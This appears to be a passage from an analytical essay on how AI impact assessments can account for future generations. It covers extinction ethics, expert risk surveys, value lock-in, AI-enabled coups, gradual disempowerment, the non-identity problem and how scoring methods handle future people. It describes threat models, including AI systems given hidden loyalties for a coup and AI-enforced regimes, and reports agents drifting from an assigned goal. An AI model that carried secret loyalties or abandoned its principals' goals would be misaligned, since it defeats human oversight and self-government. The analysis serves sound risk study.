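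One objection to Frick is that if humanity is valuable in itself, that seems to count in favour of keeping it going even if everyone suffers. Frick can reply that other considerations, such as terrible suffering, might outweigh this value. An assessor still has to decide how much weight the value deserves.

Samuel Scheffler starts from what matters to people now alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early in that world, yet Scheffler thinks many activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher might stop work because a cure would come too late to help anyone, and even a historian or a novelist might lose motivation.

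In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues that people's own attachments and values give them reasons to care about the future of humanity. If he is right, people depend on future generations for much of the meaning in their own lives. The reasons he describes apply to an imagined decline of humanity caused by AI companions, even if nobody dies early.

The argument rests partly on a guess about how people would react. Susan Wolf, who comments on Scheffler in the same 2013 book, doubts that people would or should sink into apathy, since they could still comfort and care for one another. Music and friendship might keep much of their value in a world without children. An assessor can accept part of Scheffler's view without settling this, because that part requires only that some important activities would lose their point. Sudden extinction differs from Scheffler's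 examples because the victims would have no time to become discouraged, but it would still destroy the future that their work was for.

### Elizabeth Finneron-Burns on harm to existing people

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is more sceptical about the value of humanity's survival. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she uses the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible explanations of why causing extinction would be wrong:

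1. It prevents people from existing.
2. It ends rational life and civilisation.
3. It causes existing people pain or early death.
4. It causes them psychological harm, such as despair at having no successors.

On Finneron-Burns's account, existing people can object to the pain, early death and despair that extinction could cause them. Prevented lives do not make extinction wrong, because someone who never exists cannot object to a principle. The loss of civilisation is not itself a complaint that a person can make on her own behalf. Finneron-Burns would not find extinction wrong if everybody freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered from it.

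Unlike a free choice of that kind, an AI catastrophe would kill people who had not agreed to the risk, so Finneron-Burns's account condemns it strongly. Her account also covers children like Mira, who will exist and could die early. This makes it useful for a company whose lawyers refuse to list people never born as affected parties, because they could accept everything she says and still have to take extinction seriously.

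Her view is harder to accept when applied to a comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of existing people, and a war that kills all of them. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second rules out everything humanity might have become. With a population of 9 billion, the first war kills 8.91 billion people and the second kills 90 million more. On Finneron-Burns's account, the second war is worse only because of those extra deaths and any extra pain and despair.

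Parfit and Finneron-Burns both count the people alive today and those born before the event among the people whom extinction can wrong, so an assessor can list these groups without choosing between the two views. They disagree about the people who are never born, so the assessor should record that loss in a separate entry and describe it as the end of humanity's future. Article 3 of the UNESCO declaration supports such an entry. Calling people who are never born rights-holders would go beyond both the Maastricht commentary and the moral reply based on future rights.

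### How likely experts think it is

Recent expert estimates vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel of AI experts, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that, over a five-year period, kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

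Those estimates include catastrophes that would leave almost 90% of people alive, so they give only a rough upper limit on how likely the experts think a fast extinction is. Any event that killed everyone within five years would qualify as a catastrophe, but a slow decline in births would not. The count also leaves out children born during the five years, about 650 million people at 130 million births a year.

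In an older survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked about extinction more directly. They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and included a question on the probability that advances in AI would one day cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered that question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some of them gave very high probabilities. The organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, whose mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, but these people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject.

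The 2023 question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, but an assessor needs to consider them separately. People living under permanent disempowerment can have their rights violated, while extinction leaves no later people. An assessor therefore cannot use the 5% figure for extinction alone.

Separate estimates for the two outcomes would also be hard to combine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome, because the outcomes may overlap or share causes. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% and the chance of permanent disempowerment is 10%. If the two were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. It would be 85% if they could never occur together, and 90% if extinction could occur only after disempowerment.

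Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, gave a higher estimate for extinction alone in September 2026. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. This is one person's judgment, and there are no past human extinctions to check it against. But if an assessor took it seriously, the possible victims would include children born during that decade.

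## Assessing lock-in, which future people would live under

An assessor can describe what lock-in would do to future people, but this is difficult because nobody knows how long an AI-backed regime could last, and because the decision that created it would also affect who was born under it.

### How regimes have ended so far

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. In its paper *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider which of the usual reasons why regimes change would remain in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

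| Cause of change | Past example | What AGI could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A single dominant power would have no outside enemy |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace a lost one |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A regime far ahead of everyone else could absorb or ban inventions |
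| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Machines could do the work of soldiers and officials |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession caused most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

### From a decision to a lasting regime

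A government that wants its constitution to last forever first has to preserve the constitution's meaning. Written text does this badly because later readers disagree about what the writers meant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an AI system that has learned in detail how the writers would decide hard cases. Officials could start a fresh copy whenever a new question came up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

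Digital data need not decay if it is stored in several copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage before the next check, the chance that most of the copies are damaged is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the government would keep them in different parts of the world.

The government then needs AI systems that enforce the constitution and keep that goal over time. These systems have to keep learning, which might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies check more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to a vote among many copies. A very cautious regime could also forbid research in philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Its values could even be incoherent, as long as it kept everyone from examining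 them.

Alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue its makers' goals, is unsolved. The researchers think a regime of this kind would face an easier version of it, because the regime would need only human-level AI and, without competitors, could use slow and expensive safety methods.

Finally, the regime has to stop rivals. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight processors that together probably matched or exceeded a human brain in computing power. At that price, one AI guard watching one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the same guard might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year. These estimates hold only if software as capable as a human guard could run on that hardware.

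Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They argue mainly that such a regime is feasible, which leaves open whether anybody would build one.

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, then uses that time to secure the next 20, and so on, doubling the period each time. Four stages would take it to year 150. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has about a 66% chance of lasting that long, while a regime with a 10% chance of falling each decade would have only a 21% chance. But this assumes that the risk per stage stays the same as the stages get longer, and it is hard to think of a past government that managed this.

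### Coups and slower routes

Such a regime could begin with a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. Military and government leaders could rely on AI systems loyal only to them instead of human supporters, and the head of an AI project could give its AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. They also warn that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts in weapons development, strategic planning or cyber offence. The assessor of a frontier model can check some of this directly, such as who can use the model without its usual restrictions.

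Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that an elite with enough AI workers could get around checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed. Elections might continue but no longer matter. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, while acknowledging high uncertainty about its scope and possible solutions.

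*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to lock-in that nobody has to plan. Governments and markets serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems depend on people's work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A state funded by its citizens' taxes also has a reason to listen to them.

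If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and a state that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but AI-driven companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics too. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but lose control over what the economy is for. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. The researchers expect the loss of influence to be "global and permanent", and they know of no concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

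Gradual disempowerment is much harder to assess than a coup, which has culprits and may depend on one model. Thousands of ordinary products, including the hiring tool, could contribute to gradual disempowerment, and assessors who examine each product separately might find little wrong with it.

### Doubts about how long lock-in would last

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would freeze values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities and nations are roughly immortal and still change their values. Software can also last forever, yet people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". He thinks permanent lock-in would require one power with stable values to take over the world. The only scenario he finds even remotely adequate for this is a single AI system suddenly outgrowing everybody else, and he considers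 that unlikely.

Hanson's examples are weaker evidence against Finnveden and colleagues, because cities and nations are run by people, whose opinions can't be reset to what they were a year earlier. But the burden of proof should stay with those who predict lock-in, since it has never happened. Holden Karnofsky, who is one of them, described his own earlier discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

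*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether AI systems keep their goals. Researchers told AI agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to do something else. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the original goal. This matters because a locked-in regime would rely on AI systems that read and check one another's work. The regime could reset a corrupted system, though, and later models may not have this fault.

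AI already helps to build the next generation of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that steering behaviour across many generations of systems would presumably be even harder than steering one. A regime could avoid this difficulty by never improving its AI, but a foreign rival might then overtake it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as a passive onlooker. He points out that English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and that farm labourers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than they were. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes one uniform global outcome unlikely.

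Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so these revolts are weak evidence that people could stop a lock-in. His argument about different countries is better, because competing powers would maintain foreign pressure, but it counts mainly against a global lock-in. A single country could still lock in its own regime, and MacAskill thinks that regime could last if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

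*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly holds that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. An assessor could describe how the AI system would affect each of these means, including elections, courts, strikes, mutiny and foreign pressure.

Claims that a regime would last millions of years matter less to the assessment than one might think. *Here Are The Pathways* uses "lock-in" for arrangements that last centuries or longer, but someone born in 2050 could spend her whole life under a regime that lasted only from 2040 to 2140. A longer regime would harm more people without making her life any worse.

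### The rights that lock-in threatens

An assessor who applies Maastricht Principle 17(l) or (m) to lock-in still has to name the rights at risk. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a treaty most states have joined, contains the four most relevant.

Article 1 gives every people the right of self-determination, which includes freely deciding its political status. Article 25 gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs and vote in genuine elections. Elections might continue under lock-in, perhaps with several parties, but they would not be genuine if the winners could not change anything important.

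Article 18 protects freedom of thought, which governments may not suspend even in an emergency. A regime that stopped people from encountering certain arguments would violate it. Article 26 guarantees equality before the law, and a lock-in could make a ruling group's privileges permanent. Lock-in also creates an inequality between generations, because the people of 2140 cannot choose the rules as the people of 2040 could. Article 26 was probably not written with this inequality in mind, so an assessor should describe it as a moral complaint.

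### Constitutions, treaties and debts also bind later people

Earlier generations bind later ones all the time. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Hardly anyone has followed his advice, because people benefit from courts that stay the same and from railways their grandparents borrowed money to build.

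The obvious difference is that later people can reverse these commitments.

| Commitment | Ordinary way out | Last resort |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Amendment, which three-quarters of the states must ratify | People replace it |
| Germany's ban on abolishing democracy by amendment | None | Germans adopt a new constitution |
| Treaty | Withdrawal or renegotiation | The state breaks it and accepts the consequences |
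| Public debt | Repayment or renegotiation | Default |
| Constitution that AI enforces | Whatever its makers allowed | None, if AI controls the police and army |

Older commitments, such as constitutions, last only as long as people continue to obey them. AI enforcement could remove that dependence, even if the text stayed the same. MacAskill suggests that if the United States built AGI-enforced institutions on the liberal values of its constitution, the country's founders might turn out to have shaped the very distant future.

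Reversibility is an imperfect test, however, because it comes in degrees. In 1825, with French warships offshore, Haiti agreed to compensate France for property lost through its independence, and Haitians finished paying off the resulting loans only in 1947. A Haitian born in 1900 had very little chance of escaping that debt, although it could eventually be paid off, unlike a permanent form of government. Some irreversible acts are also welcome, such as the eradication of smallpox, which few people born in 2100 will want to undo.

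A better test is whether the people living under an arrangement could change it without unbearable hardship if they came to want to. The destruction of smallpox passes because later people keep their power over their own laws. The Haitian debt comes close to failing. A dictatorship fails even if the dictator could abolish it tomorrow, because the people living under it don't have that choice. The test also has to cover whether people can come to want a change, because a regime might prevent that too.

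### Would the people under lock-in have existed without it?

Suppose that in 2030 a parliament adopts a Charter that gives an AI system permanent control of the courts, the police and the electoral commission. The system bars any party that wants to repeal the Charter. Tomas is born in 2130. He has a home, good doctors and many friends, and is glad to be alive, but he cannot vote for anyone who would change how his country is governed.

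If parliament had voted no, Tomas would almost certainly never have been born. The Charter affected where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Tomas's existence depends on 15 conceptions after the vote: his own and those of his 2 parents, 4 grandparents and 8 great-grandparents. Even if each had a 90% chance of happening in exactly the same way without the Charter, the chance of all 15 doing so would be only about 21%, and the real chance is far lower.

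This leads to the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*:

1. If parliament had rejected the Charter, Tomas would not have existed.
2. His life is worth living.
3. A decision harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. So the vote for the Charter did not harm Tomas.

The same reasoning applies to nearly everyone alive in 2130. It hardly applies to Ana, whom the dam flood injures in 2066, because a hidden software flaw changes almost nothing about who meets whom before the gates open. It also doesn't apply to a girl who is eight when parliament votes on the Charter. She exists either way and loses a vote she would have had, so an assessor can list her as a victim without settling any philosophical question. But if the regime lasts for centuries, most of the people under it will be in Tomas's position.

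### Replies to the non-identity problem

Most replies reject step 3. The philosopher Lukas Meyer defends a threshold notion of harm, on which a decision can harm people by causing them to live below a minimum standard, whatever the alternative would have been. If the minimum includes basic political rights, Tomas lives below it. This notion is practical for assessors because human rights already provide a list of minimum standards. Its weakness is that someone has to set the minimum. If it covers only food, health and safety, Tomas lives above it and the Charter has not harmed him.

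Another reply is that people can be wronged without being made worse off. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986), James Woodward imagines an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Similarly, the Charter may violate Tomas's right to political participation even though he owes his existence to it.

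Parfit replied to arguments of this kind that someone who is glad to be alive might waive the right. Tomas might do so, but he can be glad to be alive without agreeing to have no effective vote. He also cannot waive the right for his neighbours.

A harder objection is that nobody can have a right that it was never possible to respect. If a child inherits a painful disease that no one can treat, it may be strange to claim that the parents violated the child's right to be free of it, since the only alternative was a different child. Lock-in differs because, once Tomas exists, the AI system could let him vote freely and he would remain the same person. Each time it prevents him from doing so, it makes him worse off than he would otherwise be. Parliament set up the system in 2030 to do this to whoever was alive. The problem is therefore less serious for lock-in than for many other decisions about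 the future.

Rahul Kumar takes a third approach in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), building on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. He asks what people owe to anyone in a certain position, without first identifying the individual. Here, that position is living under institutions that earlier people set up. Anyone in that position has good reason to reject a principle that lets their predecessors make those institutions unchangeable, so parliament wrongs whoever ends up living under them. Critics can reply that Tomas, as an individual, has a strong reason to accept the principle, because he would not exist without the Charter. Kumar's approach requires treating that fact as irrelevant, which not everyone will accept.

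Parfit thought such choices could be objectionable without being worse for anyone in particular. On his view, if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. An assessor can use this principle to compare the population under the Charter with the freer population that would otherwise have lived. The principle explains why the Charter is a bad choice, but it doesn't give Tomas a complaint of his own.

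The most useful reply for an assessor who wants to record a rights violation is that the Charter denies Tomas something he could have had in his lifetime. This reply works best with a list of minimum rights like the one in the Covenant. An assessor who rejects the reply can still use Parfit's comparison.

### A comfortable population that approves

Now suppose that Tomas and everybody he knows like the Charter. This may be a more realistic picture of lock-in than a secret police state. MacAskill expects that the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse its ruler, because the regime would have designed people to do so. Such a regime might not need surveillance, since nobody would ever rebel.

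It matters why Tomas approves. If he has read the Charter's critics, argued about it with friends and concluded that it is a good system, his opinion is evidence in its favour, and he loses little unless he changes his mind. But if AI teachers kept all criticism from him, or designers chose his preferences before he was born, he would have approved of any charter. An assessor can then learn very little from his approval, and the regime has violated his freedom of thought as well as his right to take part in politics.

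The regime would differ from parents and schools, which also shape everybody's values, because it would have no competition. Parents and schools compete with friends, books and one another, and teenagers often resist their influence.

People who think that only well-being matters will see little wrong with a happy lock-in, but the philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Tomas is in a similar position if his comfort depends on a system he has no control over.

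Even someone who cares only about well-being has a practical reason to worry about lock-in, because the values that the regime preserves may be wrong. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an AI system whose makers in 2026 give too little weight to the welfare of the far future or to the possibility that digital minds have feelings. By 2050 people recognise the mistake, but the system is too entrenched to change. The scenario is speculative, but people have made similar errors in the past. Many of the men who could vote in Britain in 1830 would probably have been content if women had never been allowed to. If a future population seems to approve of its regime, that may likewise be because some people were never asked.

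A comfortable lock-in is less bad than a cruel one, but it still takes away people's power to correct mistakes. The assessor should describe that loss without inventing suffering to justify including it.

### Is entrenching human rights a form of lock-in?

Making human rights permanent to protect people in 2140 from lock-in would also lock in something they had not chosen, and they may come to think that some of those rights are mistaken. The Maastricht Principles face the same objection, since they list rights that people now alive should secure for people who had no part in writing the list.

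Finnveden and colleagues accept that it might be good to make some basic human rights last, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over. They suggest institutions that resist all change except through a few approved processes, such as voting and moral reflection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this problem the "lock-in paradox", because society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

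Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries and protect a long period of reflection could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent, because it would also be strong enough to impose its own values. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives a similar warning about technology that could permanently fix how AI systems behave, since the same method could preserve either respect for state sovereignty or some malicious principle.

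A partial answer is to entrench only the rights that let people change everything else, such as free speech, free thought and the vote. This would leave later people more choices than a permanent rule about property or religion, but it would still settle some questions in advance. For example, if the vote were permanently limited to humans, people in 2140 could not extend it to AI systems, even if those systems seemed to have feelings.

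Asking whether later people could change an arrangement also helps distinguish lock-in from entrenchment. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy, but this is not lock-in, because people enforce the rule and Germans could still replace the whole constitution. Giving an AI system permanent power to enforce the same rule would create lock-in, however good the rule is. If people enforce such rules, a future majority could take rights away from a minority, and no one alive now can rule that out without taking the decision away from everyone who comes later.

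## Recording and scoring future generations on an assessment form

An assessor who concludes that an AI system could kill children born in 2030, or leave people born in 2100 without an effective vote, has to record this on a form. Most forms suit hiring tools and benefit checks better than frontier models. Some have space for people not yet born but give little guidance on how to describe them. In one scoring method, adding billions of them to the victims does not change the result.

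### Whom the forms let an assessor list

Three of the forms directly concern human rights. The first follows Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces in full. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed the second, a much longer questionnaire, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, which they wrote at the UK's Alan Turing Institute for the Council of Europe. The third is HUDERIA, a shorter and looser methodology that governments later approved. It appears in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026).

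| Form | People on the list | Period | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Categories "likely to be affected by its use in the specific context" | How long the organisation intends to use the system | No mention |
| Leslie and colleagues | Rights-holders whom the system affects over time, directly or indirectly | Five bands, from under a year to over 60 years | The longest band is "over lifetimes and across future generations" |
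| Council of Europe | People and groups whom the system may affect | The widest time scale on which it could affect them, with no bands | "Future affected persons" |

The period recorded under Article 27 is how long the system is meant to be used, but its harm can last longer. A council that plans to use a benefits tool for five years can write "five years", even if a family that the tool wrongly rejects stays in debt for twenty. An assessor who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could leave it out, because Article 27 covers only harm that is "likely". The article also exempts AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, which may stay in service for decades.

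Leslie and colleagues refer to future generations explicitly, but their time bands measure how long the effects last, not who suffers them. If an assessor completes the form in 2026, a harm in 2041 would fall in the 10-to-20-year band, although it could affect 14-year-olds born after the assessment. The longest band would include a harm in 2096, which a baby born in 2026 might live to suffer. The assessor therefore needs to record separately when the harm could happen and when its victims would be born.

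The Council of Europe dropped the bands and the answer about future generations. Its example of a long-term effect is a system that helps a national migration agency classify visa and citizenship applications. The phrase "future affected persons" could mean next year's visa applicants or people born in 2100, so an assessor may include the second group but does not have to. The guidance is not binding, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting its AI treaty, so the phrase does not prove Basson and colleagues' claim that the treaty covers future generations.

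One of the Council of Europe's questions is particularly useful for assessing lock-in. The assessor considers whether a system could do wider damage to human rights or democracy in combination with other systems that serve similar functions. This could let the assessor consider gradual disempowerment when assessing a single product. But the guidance lets an assessor stop early if the effects are "insignificant or unlikely", and a hurried assessor could dismiss extinction as unlikely. It would be better to continue whenever the harm is extremely serious, even if it is improbable.

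### Standards, codes and company frameworks

Other documents are broader but less specific about victims. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. A society outlives its present members, so an assessor could enter people born in 2100 under "societies", but assessors would need more than that heading to remind them to do so.

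UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment (2023) includes a question, quoted by Mantelero, on whether an organisation has carefully considered "non-algorithmic options" for the same goal. The question does not mention future people, but it could protect them, because a solution without AI may avoid an irreversible hazard. Mantelero wants assessors to ask about alternatives at the start and again at the end, when they know more about the risks.

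Developers of the most capable models can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code lists these risks by hazard, so a developer can assess all four without considering when the victims would be born. But it also treats effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse as one characteristic of a systemic risk, which gives an assessor a reason to discuss extinction and lock-in.

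The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns severe harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Children born after a model's release count towards the number of dead or injured like anyone else. But a lock-in that killed few people and left the economy intact might not reach either threshold, no matter how long it lasted. Neither OpenAI's framework nor the EU's Code requires a developer to list future generations as an affected group.

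### Scale, scope and irremediability

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies three criteria for judging how severe a harm is. Scale is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it, so death has a greater scale than a late benefit payment. Scope is how many people suffer it. Irremediability is the extent to which they cannot be restored to their previous position.

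In a 2012 guide from the UN human rights office, the scope of a harm includes people who will suffer it later, for example from the delayed effects of pollution. The guide doesn't say whether these people must already be alive. The Council of Europe uses the same three ideas, but calls the third "reversibility" and adds two things to scope: how long the effects last and how vulnerable the victims are.

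Irremediability is easy to apply to living people. If a benefits tool wrongly rejects a claimant, the agency can pay her what it owes, although it may not be able to give back the home she lost in the meantime. Irremediability is harder to apply to Tomas, born in 2130 under the locked-in Charter. He has no earlier position to return to, because he has never had an effective vote. The assessor should instead ask whether anyone could give him one during his lifetime.

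Assessors also risk circular reasoning when they record the hazard as "lock-in", because the term already implies that the hazard is irreversible. The form still needs evidence that the usual means of correction would fail.

A reversible harm can also become irreversible quickly. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irremediable if it delayed. An army could probably defeat an AI-assisted coup in its first week, but perhaps not once AI systems run the army. Recording when a harm would become irreversible is therefore more useful than writing "irreversible" alone.

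The Council of Europe ranks responses to a harm from best to worst: avoid it, reduce it, restore the victims, compensate them. For extinction and lock-in, only the first two are realistic, so the measures on the form have to work before the harm occurs.

### How the Turing Institute's index works

In the Turing proposal, Leslie and colleagues calculate a risk index for each possible harm by adding three numbers:

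**Risk index = gravity + number affected + likelihood**

Gravity runs from 1 for a minor harm to 4 for a catastrophic one. The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million, and 2 for more than a million. The sum is the severity score, which is at most 6. Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

Totals can range from 2.5 to 10. A total of up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The following invented cases show how these bands apply to a catastrophe.

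| Case | Gravity | Number | Severity | Likelihood | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare tool wrongly stops payments for some months; 2 million claimants | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 (high) |
| Medical system may kill one patient | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 (high) |
| Extinction; 8 billion living people | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 (high) |
| Extinction; the same people and 10 billion born later | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 (high) |

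The third and fourth cases have the same score because the top band begins just above one million people. The living population is already about 8,000 times that, so adding everyone expected to be born this century does not change the score. An assessor therefore cannot use this score to make the form reflect those people.

The ceiling is only part of the reason that counting future people has so little effect on the index. Each band also covers about ten times as many people as the one before but adds only half a point. If Leslie and colleagues had added more bands on this pattern, 8 billion people would score 3.5 and 18 billion would score 4. Adding 10 billion future people would then raise the index by half a point, less than changing the likelihood from "unlikely" to "possible" does.

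Counting future people can change the risk rating of a smaller system. Suppose a regional welfare tool affects 90,000 people today but 160,000 over thirty years, including some who are not yet born. Counting all of them raises the score for the number of people affected from 1 to 1.5. If the harm is critical (3) and possible (2), the index rises from 6 to 6.5, and the risk changes from moderate to high. The form covers the number of rights-holders affected "over time", so an assessor can count future people if they accept that people not yet born will be rights-holders.

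Losing the right to life gets a gravity score of 4 whether one patient dies or everyone does, and the number of people affected adds at most another 1.5 points. The likely death of one patient therefore scores higher in the table than an unlikely extinction.

The likelihood scale is also coarse. Leslie and colleagues attach no percentages to its four levels, so chances of one in a hundred and one in a million could both be "unlikely". Choosing "possible" instead of "unlikely" for extinction would raise the index from 7 to 8, or very high risk, which is a bigger change than billions of additional victims would make. Leslie and colleagues partly allow for this by asking experts and affected people to confirm that a harm is unlikely if it still scores as high risk.

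### What happens to the answer about future generations

The answer "across future generations" marks the system as having a major risk factor but does not enter the index. It can also lead to two extra safeguards: an oversight board that represents affected communities, and a full human rights impact assessment. In their summary of the rules, Leslie and colleagues recommend both for a system that could affect more than 100,000 people for over ten years, if at least one listed harm is "possible" or worse.

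The last condition could exclude the most serious hazards. If an assessor rates every harm from a frontier model as "unlikely", the model does not meet this rule, even if one of those harms is extinction. The message attached to the question omits the likelihood condition, so the two parts of the form conflict. An assessor worried about future generations has good reason to follow the message, because an oversight board is most useful when a mistake cannot be corrected later.

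The proposal contains other errors. Leslie and colleagues classify a likely, serious harm affecting up to 10,000 people as high risk, but under their scoring it totals 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. Their table of possible results also has no column for a severity of 2, which a minor harm to 50,000 people would produce. It is safer to calculate the total directly than to rely on the examples.

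Leslie and colleagues intended the index only for a preliminary stage, to decide how thorough the later work should be. It leaves out irremediability, which the assessor considers in the main assessment. There, severity comes before probability, so extinction no longer ranks level with an interrupted benefit payment just because it is unlikely. But a busy company might stop after the preliminary stage and report the score as its conclusion.

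An earlier Council of Europe draft still included a "risk calibration mechanism" that combined scale, scope and likelihood. In the adopted guidance, the Council leaves the choice of method to authorities and project teams, and suggests that a scoring method for democracy and the rule of law could consider widespread and long-lasting effects. That suggestion suits lock-in better than the Turing index, which gives a harm to democracy lasting 10 years the same score as one lasting 500 if the gravity, number of people affected and likelihood are the same.

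### Mantelero's objections to scoring

Mantelero thinks assessors should estimate risk on a scale from low to very high, but he objects to a single index that combines the effects on different rights. In law, each right needs separate consideration, and protecting one well cannot make up for damaging another. For example, keeping personal data safe does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable.

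This objection applies to an assessor who averages the scores for different harms. Suppose a frontier model scores 4 for privacy, 4 for property and 10 for self-determination. The average is 6, a moderate risk, although one of the harms has the worst score possible. The objection does not apply to the Turing index as Leslie and colleagues designed it, because they calculate a separate number for each harm and let the highest one determine how much care the whole project needs.

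Mantelero also points out that a scale from low to very high only ranks harms, whereas a thermometer measures real quantities. The index's gravity scores work the same way as that scale, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The shared score of 7 for interrupted benefit payments and extinction therefore means little. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are ordinal and that nobody can reduce human rights risks to a quantified cost-benefit analysis, but many readers will still compare the totals.

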